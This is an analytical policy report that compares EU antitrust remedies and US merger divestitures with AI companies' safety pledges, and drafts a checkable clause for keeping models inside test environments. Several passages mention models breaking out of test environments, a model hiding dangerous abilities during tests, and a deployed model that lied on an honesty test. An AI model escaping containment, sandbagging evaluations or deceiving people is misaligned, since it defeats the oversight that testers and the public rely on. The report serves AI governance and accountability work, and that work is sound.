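Most of these offers concerned conduct. *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies* (Kar, Dewald and Noelanders, 2025) lists 38 commitment decisions with purely behavioural remedies, six with structural remedies and seven with behavioural remedies that had "structural elements". In the last group, a company might transfer airport slots to a rival, give others a right of access they can enforce directly, or run two parts of its business separately. All six structural commitments were in energy markets, where a pipeline or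 a power station can be sold whole.

For the twelve case studies, the team excluded decisions that only ordered a company to stop, those still before the courts and those the courts had annulled. It took five of the seven remaining prohibition decisions and seven of the 49 remaining commitment decisions. It ranked the commitment decisions by signs of importance, such as the length of the text, the number of downloads from the Commission's website and the space the press release gave to the remedy. It then chose from the top of the ranking while making sure the sample covered different industries, years and types of remedy.

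The evidence came from public records and 60 oral or written interviews with Commission officials, the companies, monitoring trustees and other firms in the affected markets. Some team members had advised on these cases, so NERA and Hoehn took no part in evaluating the Microsoft case, and Hoehn also took no part in the Mastercard evaluation.

*How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*, which several of the study's co-authors published with Wolters Kluwer, explains that the study judged success by comparing what happened in the market with the objective the Commission had stated in its decision. Arenas (2025), another co-author, listed the verdicts case by case in *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*. There are thirteen verdicts because the team judged two Microsoft remedies separately.

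| Case | Route | What the company had to do | Type | Implemented | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2004 | Prohibition | Offer Windows without the media player | Behavioural | Fully | No |
| Microsoft, 2004 | Prohibition | Give rivals technical information | Behavioural | Partly | Partly |
| Mastercard, 2007 | Prohibition | Limit the fees banks charge each other on card payments | Behavioural | No | No |
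| Rambus, 2009 | Commitment | Cap patent royalties | Behavioural | Fully | Partly |
| British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia, 2010 | Commitment | Release airport slots to rivals | Mixed | Partly | Partly |
| ENI, 2010 | Commitment | Sell stakes in gas pipelines | Structural | Fully | Partly |
| E-books, 2012 | Commitment | Change contracts between Apple and publishers | Behavioural | Fully | Partly |
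| Deutsche Bahn, 2013 | Commitment | Open the supply of power for trains | Mixed | Fully | Fully |
| Motorola, 2014 | Prohibition | Remove clauses from a patent settlement | Behavioural | Fully | Fully |
| ARA, 2016 | Prohibition | Sell part of a waste-collection network | Structural | Fully | Fully |
| AB InBev, 2019 | Prohibition | Label beer in more than one language | Behavioural | Fully | Fully |
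| Broadcom, 2020 | Commitment | Drop exclusivity terms | Behavioural | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Aspen, 2021 | Commitment | Cap the prices of cancer medicines | Behavioural | Fully | Fully |

Excluding Broadcom, the companies fully implemented nine of the twelve remedies. Five of the twelve were fully effective, five were partly effective, and two were ineffective. These counts match the paper's summary, in which three quarters of the remedies were fully implemented and less than half were fully effective.

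Companies fully implemented five of the six remedies they had negotiated and four of the six that were imposed. Two of the negotiated remedies and three of the imposed ones were fully effective. These figures show no difference between the groups, because both totals (nine implemented and five effective) are odd and a gap of one is the smallest possible. They are therefore not evidence of a trade-off in which companies more readily carry out promises they chose but choose promises that achieve less. Polo and Rey's bargaining model would predict that the chosen promises achieve less.

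Imposed and negotiated remedies also overlap. Two of the three imposed remedies that fully worked were partly negotiated, because ARA, an Austrian recycling company, and the brewer AB InBev cooperated with the Commission and proposed the remedies themselves in return for lower fines.

### How much twelve cases can show

The team chose the twelve cases for their prominence, not at random. Even in a random sample, five successes out of twelve would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 72%. Prominent cases may also have been harder to fix than average, in which case the results understate how often remedies succeed in general, but nobody has graded the other 42 eligible commitment decisions.

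Interviews can be biased, since a company has reason to report that it complied, a rival has reason to complain, and the officials who designed a remedy may judge it favorably. The team tried to balance these views but sometimes had little evidence to work with. Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix?*, another account of the study, describes a case in which the company had formally complied, no trustee had monitored it, and the main firms in the market all refused to comment. The team could not verify how far the company had complied or what difference this had made.

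The team also could not observe the same markets without the remedies. If prices fell after a commitment, new technology or a new competitor might have brought them down anyway. In prohibition decisions, the remedy takes effect together with an order to stop the conduct, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Arenas explains that a proper statistical analysis would have limited the team to far fewer cases.

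In *EC study advocates for faster and more efficient EU antitrust remedies* (2025), the law firm Simmons & Simmons raises a different objection. It warns of hindsight bias, because the study judges old decisions with knowledge that officials lacked at the time. This is a fair objection to blaming those officials, but it matters less for finding out how often remedies work.

The team measured each remedy against its own stated aim, so remedies with modest aims succeeded more easily. A remedy meant only to stop a practice succeeded as soon as the company complied, but compliance might not be enough when the Commission also wanted to undo the damage. Ibáñez Colomo, in *Remedies in EU antitrust law*, finds it unclear whether EU law allows the more ambitious aim of recreating the competition that would have existed without the violation.

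In the table, none of the seven remedies from before 2013 was fully effective, while all five that the authors could judge from 2013 onwards were. They see this as a sign that the Commission learned from experience, and it may well have. But the five decisions they excluded because of pending court cases, including those on Google's shopping service and Android, all date from 2017 to 2019. Rival shopping services complained for years that Google's remedy did not help them. Leaving out such cases probably makes the recent record look better than it was.

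### Rambus and Deutsche Bahn

Rambus and Deutsche Bahn both kept their commitments in full, with different results.

Rambus designs memory technology and licenses its patents to chip manufacturers. In the 1990s it belonged to JEDEC, the industry body that sets standards for memory chips. According to the Centre for Competition Policy (2009), Rambus kept quiet about its patents until JEDEC had adopted the standard, which lawyers call a patent ambush. By then manufacturers could not easily switch, since chips built to the standard had 95% of the market.

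Rambus offered to charge no royalties for the two chip standards adopted while it was a JEDEC member, and at most 1.5% for later generations. The technology news site Hexus reported that Rambus had been charging 3.5% for one of the older standards. After the market test, Rambus clarified that the commitments would still apply if it sold its patents. The Commission accepted the offer in December 2009.

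Royalties fell, but by less than expected. *Fixing the fix?* attributes this to the Commission stepping in after the market had already adapted to the patent holder's prices. The cap reduced what manufacturers paid but left them dependent on the same patents. It could not return them to the point when they might have chosen a different technology.

Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway, ran trains and supplied the electricity that other operators' trains needed. Mondaq's *European Commission relieves Deutsche Bahn of duty to meet commitments decision* describes the Commission's concern that only companies in the Deutsche Bahn group could get the full discounts on that electricity. The result would be a margin squeeze, in which a rival freight operator would pay more for power than the Deutsche Bahn trains it competed with and might never make a lasting profit.

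Deutsche Bahn agreed to charge for electricity separately from the use of its power lines, and to let other electricity companies supply trains over those lines. The Commission could have asked for a price cap here too, but these commitments let rail operators buy electricity elsewhere if they found Deutsche Bahn's too expensive. Enough operators switched that the Commission ended the commitments early.

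How well a price cap works depends on how accurately the authority estimates the right price. Deutsche Bahn's customers could check for themselves whether its price was too high, and they had a reason to keep checking. This probably explains much of the difference in results, although railway power in one country was also an easier market to open to competition than a worldwide chip standard.

Price caps can work, however. The pharmaceutical company Aspen had raised the prices of six old cancer medicines, in some cases by several hundred percent. In 2021 it agreed to cut them by an average of 73% and cap them for ten years. Because the harm was the price itself, lowering the price removed it, and the study rated the remedy fully effective.

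### Behavioural and structural remedies

The study concluded that purely behavioural remedies were the least likely to work. Of those it could judge, three of eight were fully effective, compared with one of two structural remedies and one of two mixed ones. *Fixing the fix?* goes further, describing structural remedies as always implemented and generally effective. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two companies, one of which only partly solved the problem. ENI, the Italian energy group, sold its stakes in three pipelines that carry gas into Italy, but one stake went to a lender controlled by the Italian state, which was a large shareholder in ENI.

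Another explanation fits the twelve cases at least as well, which is that remedies worked when the required act was close to the result the Commission wanted. AB InBev had kept cheap beer from the Netherlands out of Belgian shops, partly by removing the French text from its packaging. Requiring the company to print labels in both French and Dutch removed that obstacle. Motorola had to delete clauses it had made Apple accept, which limited Apple's right to challenge patents. By contrast, the order on Microsoft's media player could work only if customers chose a product they had no reason to want.

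Microsoft's other remedy depended on the company's own effort. The Commission ordered it to give rivals the technical information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. *Fixing the fix?* reports that the documents Microsoft supplied were incomplete and unusable, and that it complied meaningfully only after years of legal battles. Only Microsoft knew what a complete set of documents would contain, so its rivals had to find the gaps by trying to build compatible software.

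A rule of this kind still helps when nothing else is available, and even a failed remedy can be useful later. According to the study, Mastercard neither implemented its remedy nor achieved the remedy's aim, but the case helped lead to a 2015 EU law that capped fees across the whole card industry.

The study ends with eighteen recommendations. The best known is to end the legal preference for behavioural over structural remedies in prohibition decisions. The study also recommends that the Commission consult outsiders on remedies it imposes, as it already must on commitments, and bring in technical experts before it settles on a design. In complex cases, the Commission could first decide whether the company broke the law and choose the remedy in a separate decision. Every remedy would come with reporting duties and usually a trustee, and the Commission would later check the results.

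They also want faster decisions. Prohibition decisions take about 45 months on average, and commitment decisions about 26. The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* records a public consultation on changing the regulation, from July to October 2025, and a workshop that December. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the Commission planned to propose changes in the third quarter of 2026, with member states reaching agreement in 2027 at the earliest.

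### American evidence on divestitures

The United States has a longer record with structural remedies because its authorities often allow a merger on condition that the companies sell their overlapping businesses. The buyer is supposed to replace the competitor lost in the merger. Unlike antitrust remedies, merger remedies are meant to prevent harm instead of ending it, but they still show how well such sales work.

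In the largest recent review, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC 2017) examined all 89 merger orders it had issued from 2006 to 2012. The orders affected 400 markets and included 79 divestitures (sales of businesses or assets) to 121 buyers. Staff did case studies of 50 orders, interviewing nearly 200 businesses and collecting sales data from almost as many. They counted an order as successful if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it.

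More than 80% of those 50 orders succeeded. Every sale of a complete, running business succeeded, while sales of selected assets, such as a single plant or product line, succeeded about 70% of the time. A buyer of selected assets may have to add what is missing, such as a sales force or a supply contract, while competing with the seller.

The FTC evaluated its own remedies, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard pointed out in the title of *FTC issues report confirming the effectiveness of its own merger remedies* (2017). The firm also noted that the study period left out two later divestitures whose buyers went bankrupt. In the best-known failure of those years, the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway merged in 2015 and sold 146 stores to Haggen, which had only 18. Haggen filed for bankruptcy before the end of the year.

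*Fixing the Fix* (Moss, 2024) lists that merger as one of three in which large divestitures failed, along with the mergers of the car rental companies Hertz and Dollar Thrifty and the mobile operators Sprint and T-Mobile. Moss argues that many such divestitures failed because the buyer could not or would not compete. She also reports a high failure rate for divestitures of generic drugs, an industry in which the FTC approves virtually all mergers subject to divestitures.

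John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, had already judged merger remedies more harshly than the FTC did. His 2015 book *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* pooled published studies of a few dozen mergers and compared the price changes that followed. On average, prices rose even where the authorities had required a remedy, and they rose more after behavioural remedies than after divestitures.

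Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, disputed this. The Heritage Foundation's *FTC Economists’ Paper Discredits Claims of Inappropriately “Weak” Merger Enforcement* quotes their objection that Kwoka's case against remedies relied on few transactions, and that some of the underlying studies did not address whether the remedy had worked. In a later rejoinder, Vita stood by their conclusion that Kwoka's methods did not allow valid statistical inference. Their criticism is a reason to trust Kwoka's averages less, but it does not show that the remedies succeeded. A price rise after a merger could mean that the remedy failed or that costs rose, and a few dozen mergers are too few to tell these explanations apart with confidence.

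Europe's experience with merger remedies falls between these views. Kar and colleagues cite the Commission's 2005 review, which rated 57% of remedies effective, and most of those were divestitures. So a divestiture spares the authority years of supervision, but it can fail if too few assets are sold or the buyer is too weak.

### Sorting the AI promises

Almost everything that frontier AI companies have promised since 2023 is behavioural. The table lists the most common promises and, for each, one way a company could keep it without reducing the risk.

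| Promise | Type | How a company could keep it and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Behavioural | The tests miss an ability that users later discover |
| Protect model weights from theft | Behavioural | A thief uses a route that the security measures do not cover |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Behavioural | The information arrives too late, or nobody can act on it |
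| Hold back a model whose risks exceed a threshold | Behavioural | The company sets the threshold too high |
| Hire an external auditor | Behavioural | The auditor finds a problem and the company releases the model anyway |
| Have a board committee oversee safety | Behavioural | The committee meets but never overrules management |

The last two promises, both from the 2026 accord, add new bodies to the company but don't change its assets or ownership, as a structural remedy would. The board can also usually dissolve a committee it created.

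The promises also differ in how directly the promised act serves its aim. Withholding a dangerous model is fairly direct, since outsiders who can't use the model can't get its help to build a weapon. The model could still cause harm from inside the company, as the break-ins from test environments showed. Hiring an auditor is much less direct, because the auditor has to find the problem, the company has to accept the finding, and the fix has to work. Judging by the twelve European cases, the accord's December deadlines are therefore the kind of duty that companies can fully carry out with little effect.

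A structural AI remedy would be a one-time change to what the company is able to do. The usual structural remedy in antitrust, selling part of the business, is poorly suited to AI. A competition authority breaks up a company because one owner has too much power, and the same assets do less harm when several owners hold them. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous under a new owner. Splitting a frontier developer in two could even add another competitor to the AI race.

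Selling only the safety testing unit might make more sense, since its staff would no longer work for the people who want to release the model. But the new firm could end up like Haggen. If it had one large customer and depended on that customer for access to models, it would be little more independent than before.

Deleting a model is closer to a true structural remedy, because it removes an asset instead of regulating its use. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos, after accusing it of misleading them about face recognition. But a company ordered to delete a frontier model would still have the data, computers and staff to train a similar one, and no order can recall weights that the company has already published.

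The mixed remedies may be the most useful example for AI companies. Deutsche Bahn kept its power lines and the airlines kept their planes, but each had to give outsiders something they could use without relying on the company's continued goodwill. An AI company could likewise give government testers permanent access to its strongest models on computers the company does not control. It could store the weights so that copying or releasing them requires a second key from an outside custodian. It could also build test environments with no physical connection to the internet, instead of promising to supervise models that are connected.

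Each of these measures would have drawbacks that a promise would not. Testers with permanent access could see trade secrets, and a custodian could delay an urgent repair or become a target for thieves. Tests in an isolated environment could not show how a model behaves on the live internet, where many customers will use it.

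## How AI companies have kept their pledges, and how wording decides what can be checked

Almost every AI pledge is behavioural, so somebody has to keep checking whether the company does what it promised. No authority has had that job, but academics, nonprofits and journalists have done it, mostly by reading what the companies publish. How much they can establish depends heavily on how the promise is worded.

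### The 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

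This gave 480 pairs of company and indicator. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The team ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two authors scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. The vague wording of the commitments was one main source of disagreement.

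OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%). The average score was 53%, and scores varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
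| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders test models | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two figures for model weights because it lists the software company Palantir once among eleven companies with no points and once with full marks. Model weights were the weakest area on either figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing had covered all the risks the commitment listed.

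A company may score low because it published little, even if it kept its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well and still score zero on weight security because it disclosed nothing. It might have good reason not to, since the details could help a thief. Still, each of the three points on weight security went to at least one company, so some disclosure is possible.

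High scores also need careful reading. Companies that make no audio or image models got full credit on the pledge to mark AI-generated content, which raised the average score for that pledge. The average among the eight companies that do make such models was 84%. The team also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

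The scores also can't show what the pledge changed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. The first group's business practices probably already fitted the commitments better, according to the study.

Some companies published their own accounts of compliance, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of them. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Either reading is defensible, and nobody had the authority to choose between them. The White House had set up no way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done, which the researchers call a key design flaw. They recommend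 commitments that are precise, fit each company's role and let the public verify compliance, for instance through a report six months after signing.

### The Seoul commitments and the 2026 scorecard

One of the Seoul promises, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, was much easier to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counts twenty signatories, including four that joined later, and twelve companies with published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

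This is the clearest evidence of broken AI pledges so far. Finding it required no scoring system because the companies had promised a specific document by a specific date, so anyone could look for it.

The content of the documents is harder to judge. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure how much the companies promised, not whether they kept those promises. The researchers acknowledge that low scores are partly natural in such a young field, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

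All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company could therefore keep its Seoul promise to publish thresholds and still leave outsiders unable to tell when a model had crossed one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the year's broadest scorecard. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

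Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments. Two of those seven, Z.ai and Mistral, still had no published framework about sixteen months after the deadline. The index describes the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. At least for Anthropic, that description comes from the company's own survey answer.

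The overall grades also cover matters such as military contracts and positions on regulation, so they do not measure how well companies keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies report, so it has to assume that official statements are true. It did not try to grade the security of model weights, the weakest area in the earlier study, because companies disclose so little about it.

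Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of the grading panel share its concerns. Those views could have lowered the grades, but they don't affect whether Mistral published a framework.

### Three disputed releases

Scorecards average over many promises, so individual releases show more clearly how a company and its critics can read the same promise differently. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several such releases. She wrote it for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, and it is a critic's account, but it includes the companies' responses.

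In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model carries out tasks on its own, as coding models do.

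If the rule had no exception for coding models, as she describes it, then xAI broke it. A narrower rule might have been sensible, but xAI should have written the exception before the release. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which was hardly honest but complied with the rule because it lied in 49% of the test cases, just under the limit.

OpenAI's dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026 and the first the company rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework required any model with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement. It said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

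Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the text was not ambiguous. Even on OpenAI's reading, the promise has a problem, because the duty would begin only when the company found long-range autonomy, and it says it has no robust way to test for that.

The evidence against Google is the weakest of the three. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

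When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update, and that people had used it for seven days when only its predecessor's evaluation had been published.

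That inference is plausible, but she does not prove it. A model that scores higher on reasoning puzzles is not necessarily more dangerous. Google may also have done every test it promised without publishing the results, in which case the dispute is about disclosure rather than testing. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did without the dates and results of those tests.

### What makes a promise checkable

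Each dispute arose from a gap in the wording. xAI's rule left room to argue about which models it covered, OpenAI's about when the duty began, and Google's about how large an improvement had to be to count. Outsiders can check a promise only if it names who must act, defines the act, sets a measurable threshold and a date, provides a record they can inspect, and bars circumvention. Antitrust commitments usually meet most of these conditions.

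Naming the company bound by a pledge matters when that company changes. SpaceX replaced xAI among the accord's signatories within ten weeks, and a careful text would say whether the new company takes on the old one's promises. Rambus, the memory-chip designer, dealt with this by confirming that its royalty caps would survive a sale of its patents. Naming the person who decides also helps. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often leave unclear who has the final say, or a veto, over steps such as pausing development.

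A pledge has to describe the promised act specifically enough that two readers would agree on what it is. In the 2023 text, companies commit to "protecting children", which could mean keeping young children away from a chatbot or stopping a model from producing images of abuse. The threshold for when the duty applies can be a number, like xAI's 50%, or a plain fact, such as whether a model has reached a computer outside its test environment.

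When a pledge has a deadline, even a company's critics can confirm that the company kept it. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that within a year its nonprofit foundation would add a director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, accepts that the appointment of Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026 met this requirement, but objects that only two of the foundation's eleven directors are now independent of the for-profit board. The dispute is now about whether the requirement was strong enough, which is more useful to argue about than whether OpenAI complied.

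A record lets people outside the company check whether it has complied. Wang and colleagues praise a web page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments and what it has done about them. The page makes the company's claims easy to find, but they are still its own claims. Dated test results and logs of who used a model are better evidence because staff create them at the time, rather than in response to criticism. An inspector could see these records in private if publishing them would be dangerous.

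An anti-circumvention clause forbids a company from following the wording of a promise while defeating its purpose, for example by moving the work to a subsidiary or calling a new model an update. Such a clause cannot fix a badly designed remedy. Microsoft did not circumvent the Commission's order when it sold Windows without the media player at full price, because the order allowed that.

### Anthropic's promises of November 2026

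On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several more concrete promises in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more capable. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

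The table compares these with earlier promises.

| Promise | Is the act clear? | Threshold or date | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Yes | February 2025 | The document |
| xAI: do not deploy a dishonest model | Yes, but xAI disputed which models it covers | 50% on MASK | The release, and the score if xAI publishes it |
| Accord: "robust internal controls" | No | Minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 | A roadmap and timeline for the controls, which each company is to announce by 31 December 2026 |
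| Anthropic: delay pretraining | Mostly | January 2027 | Only what the company reports |
| Anthropic: wait before using a model for capabilities research | Partly | 14 days | Only what the company reports |
| Anthropic: hold back new frontier models | Yes | None; "improve" has no measure | Whether a new model is on sale |

Anthropic's two dated promises are far more definite than the accord's wording. An employee who knew that pretraining had begun in mid-December, or that researchers had used a new model on its third day, would know that the company had broken a promise. With vaguer wording, whistleblowers have to argue about what a promise meant before they can report a breach.

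People outside Anthropic are less able to check, because they cannot see a training run start and have only the company's word for when it would have started without the delay. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so someone would have to define how large an experiment can be before it counts as pretraining. The 14-day wait needs a defined starting point, such as the end of training, and a definition of capabilities research. For example, asking the new model to fix a bug in a training program might or might not count.

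The pause on releases has the opposite weakness. The public will see when Anthropic sells a new frontier model, but nobody can tell whether the filters have improved enough, because the company named no test for them. Anthropic could fix this by publishing a target for the share of attacks the filters must stop. To make the two dated promises checkable, it could let an outsider inspect its computing and access logs.

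### Rewriting "robust internal controls"

Duball quotes the 2026 accord's phrase "robust internal controls", which covers everything from monitoring a model's abilities to preventing it from hacking. No single event would clearly breach that pledge. A company whose model broke into a hospital's computers could still say its controls were robust and it had been unlucky.

An antitrust lawyer would first divide the phrase into separate duties. The invented clause below covers just one of them, keeping models inside their test environments, which several companies had failed to do before the accord. Its numbers are only examples.

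> 1. From 31 January 2027, the Company will ensure that a Covered Model in a test environment can connect only to addresses on a list signed by the Company's head of security.
> 2. A Covered Model is any AI model, released or not, that the Company or an affiliate has trained or modified and that can run programs.
> 3. Before the Company first uses a test environment, staff who did not build it will spend at least 40 hours trying to reach an address that is not on the list. If they succeed, the Company will run no Covered Model there until it has closed the gap and a repeat of the test has found no others.
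> 4. If a Covered Model reaches an address that is not on the list, the Company will stop the test and report the event to the Authority within 72 hours.
> 5. The Company will keep its lists, connection logs and test results for three years, and show them to the Authority within five working days of a request.
> 6. The Company will not circumvent these commitments by any act or omission, including by moving tests to a contractor or renaming a model.
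> 7. These commitments end on 31 January 2030.

An inspector could now answer most questions from the records, such as whether the head of security signed the list, whether the staff spent 40 hours on the test, whether any of them had built the environment, and whether the logs show a connection to an address that was not on the list. xAI's argument about its coding model would fail under this wording, because the second point covers any model that can run programs, whatever its purpose.

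Whoever drafts the clause must also decide whether every escape counts as a breach, which the accord's phrase leaves unclear. Under the first point, every escape does, however hard the staff tried to prevent it. This gives the company a strong reason to be careful, but also a reason to keep quiet about accidents. A milder version would treat only a skipped test or an unreported escape as a breach. That would probably bring more accidents to light, but it would also excuse some that better work could have prevented.

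The clause also needs an "Authority", and without one the fourth and fifth points would be meaningless. The accord doesn't name one, but the companies could agree to report to the government's task force or another outside body.

Even full compliance would not guarantee safety. A model might escape through an approved address, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a site it is allowed to download software from. Dangerous biological knowledge, theft of weights and misuse by customers would each need its own clause, so a complete set might run to dozens of pages and would take the six companies a long time to negotiate.

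### What precision costs

This duty is relatively easy to write down because computer security has settled ideas about addresses, logs and access. Other parts of AI safety lack such settled ideas. Nobody knows what score on an honesty test makes a model safe to release, so xAI's 50% threshold was clear but not well founded. A company that commits to such a number may focus on getting under it while the real danger is something the test doesn't measure.

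Tests also go out of date. The Future of Life Institute notes that new models increasingly score so near the top of capability benchmarks that the benchmarks no longer separate them. Stelling and colleagues raise the worse possibility that a model might hide a dangerous ability during a test. Checking a promise tied to a named test would then show that the company had complied but reveal little about the risk.

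A precise threshold also puts pressure on the people who measure whether a system has crossed it. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first framework, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not think this led the company to make unreasonable judgements, but people can more easily reach the convenient answer in good faith when the test is less certain.

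Some commentators therefore prefer looser promises for now. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that rules for poorly understood harms are hard to write in advance, and that voluntary practice can show what works before it becomes law, as it did in aviation. He also warns that AI may be moving too fast for this gradual approach, and that companies can drop a voluntary promise whenever they like. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as an opponent of detailed legal standards, thinks technologists are better placed than policymakers to lead on standards.

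This is a good argument against fixing technical thresholds too early, but a much weaker one against naming who decides, setting a date for a test or keeping the results. Stelling and colleagues found that a company combining its peers' best practices would score 75% on governance, which includes decision-making and oversight, but only 39% on risk analysis. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risks may still be in development.

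Google could have promised, for example, to evaluate every model or mode it offers to the public, to publish the date and results within a week of release, and to name the executive who approved the release. It would then not have needed to define a "material increase in performance." OpenAI could have promised to apply its misalignment safeguards to any model rated "High" for cybersecurity unless a named executive published reasons for an exception.

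Promises of this kind have the same weakness as the accord's December deadlines, because a company can follow the procedure perfectly and still release a dangerous model. But they would leave a dated record of what the company knew and who approved the release. As the tests improve, that record would also help the company and its critics choose a threshold based on some evidence.

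## Monitoring trustees and AI auditors

Dated test results and connection logs help only if somebody outside the company reads them. A monitoring trustee does this in many EU commitment decisions, sometimes for years. The six companies in the 2026 accord have agreed to hire external auditors for a similar purpose. Companies pay their trustees and will presumably pay their auditors, so the two arrangements differ mainly in who chooses the monitor and who receives the findings.

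### How a monitoring trustee works

The European Commission (2003) published a model contract for trustees, called the trustee mandate, and revised it in 2013. The contract was written for mergers, where the trustee oversees a business that the merging companies have agreed to sell. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission has issued no comparable guidance for antitrust remedies, so lawyers adapt the merger contract to each commitment decision.

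Soon after the decision, the company sends the Commission the names of one or more proposed trustees, a draft contract and an outline of the work. The Commission can reject a candidate or change the contract. If it rejects everyone, the company has a week to propose at least two more candidates. If the Commission rejects those too, it names a trustee itself, and the company has to appoint that person or firm.

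The company and the trustee then sign the contract, and the company pays the fees. In its notes on the model text, the European Commission nevertheless describes a three-way relationship. The trustee acts on the Commission's behalf and follows a work plan the Commission has approved. The Commission, but not the company, may give the trustee orders at any time.

Under the model text, the trustee can see any of the company's books, records, sites and technical information it needs for the job, and can question managers and other staff. The company must provide an office on its premises. The trustee reports to the Commission in writing at fixed intervals, and immediately if it has good reason to think the company is breaking a commitment. The trustee cannot punish anyone, and the Commission decides whether to act on a report.

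Before signing, the trustee must disclose any business it does with the company. During the mandate it may not take on work that would create a conflict of interest, and for some time afterwards its team members need the Commission's approval to work for the company. If a conflict appears or the trustee neglects its duties, the Commission can require the company to replace it. The company needs the Commission's consent to replace the trustee on its own initiative, so it cannot dismiss one over an unwelcome report. The old trustee may have to stay until the new one has taken over.

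The prospect of future appointments may influence a trustee more than its current fee, though the fee looks like the more obvious weakness. According to *Remedies in EU Merger Control*, only a handful of people and firms offer trustee services. They depend on companies to nominate them and on the Commission to approve them, so they have reason to avoid a reputation for being either hostile to companies or soft on them. Nobody seems to have measured which of these two pressures is stronger.

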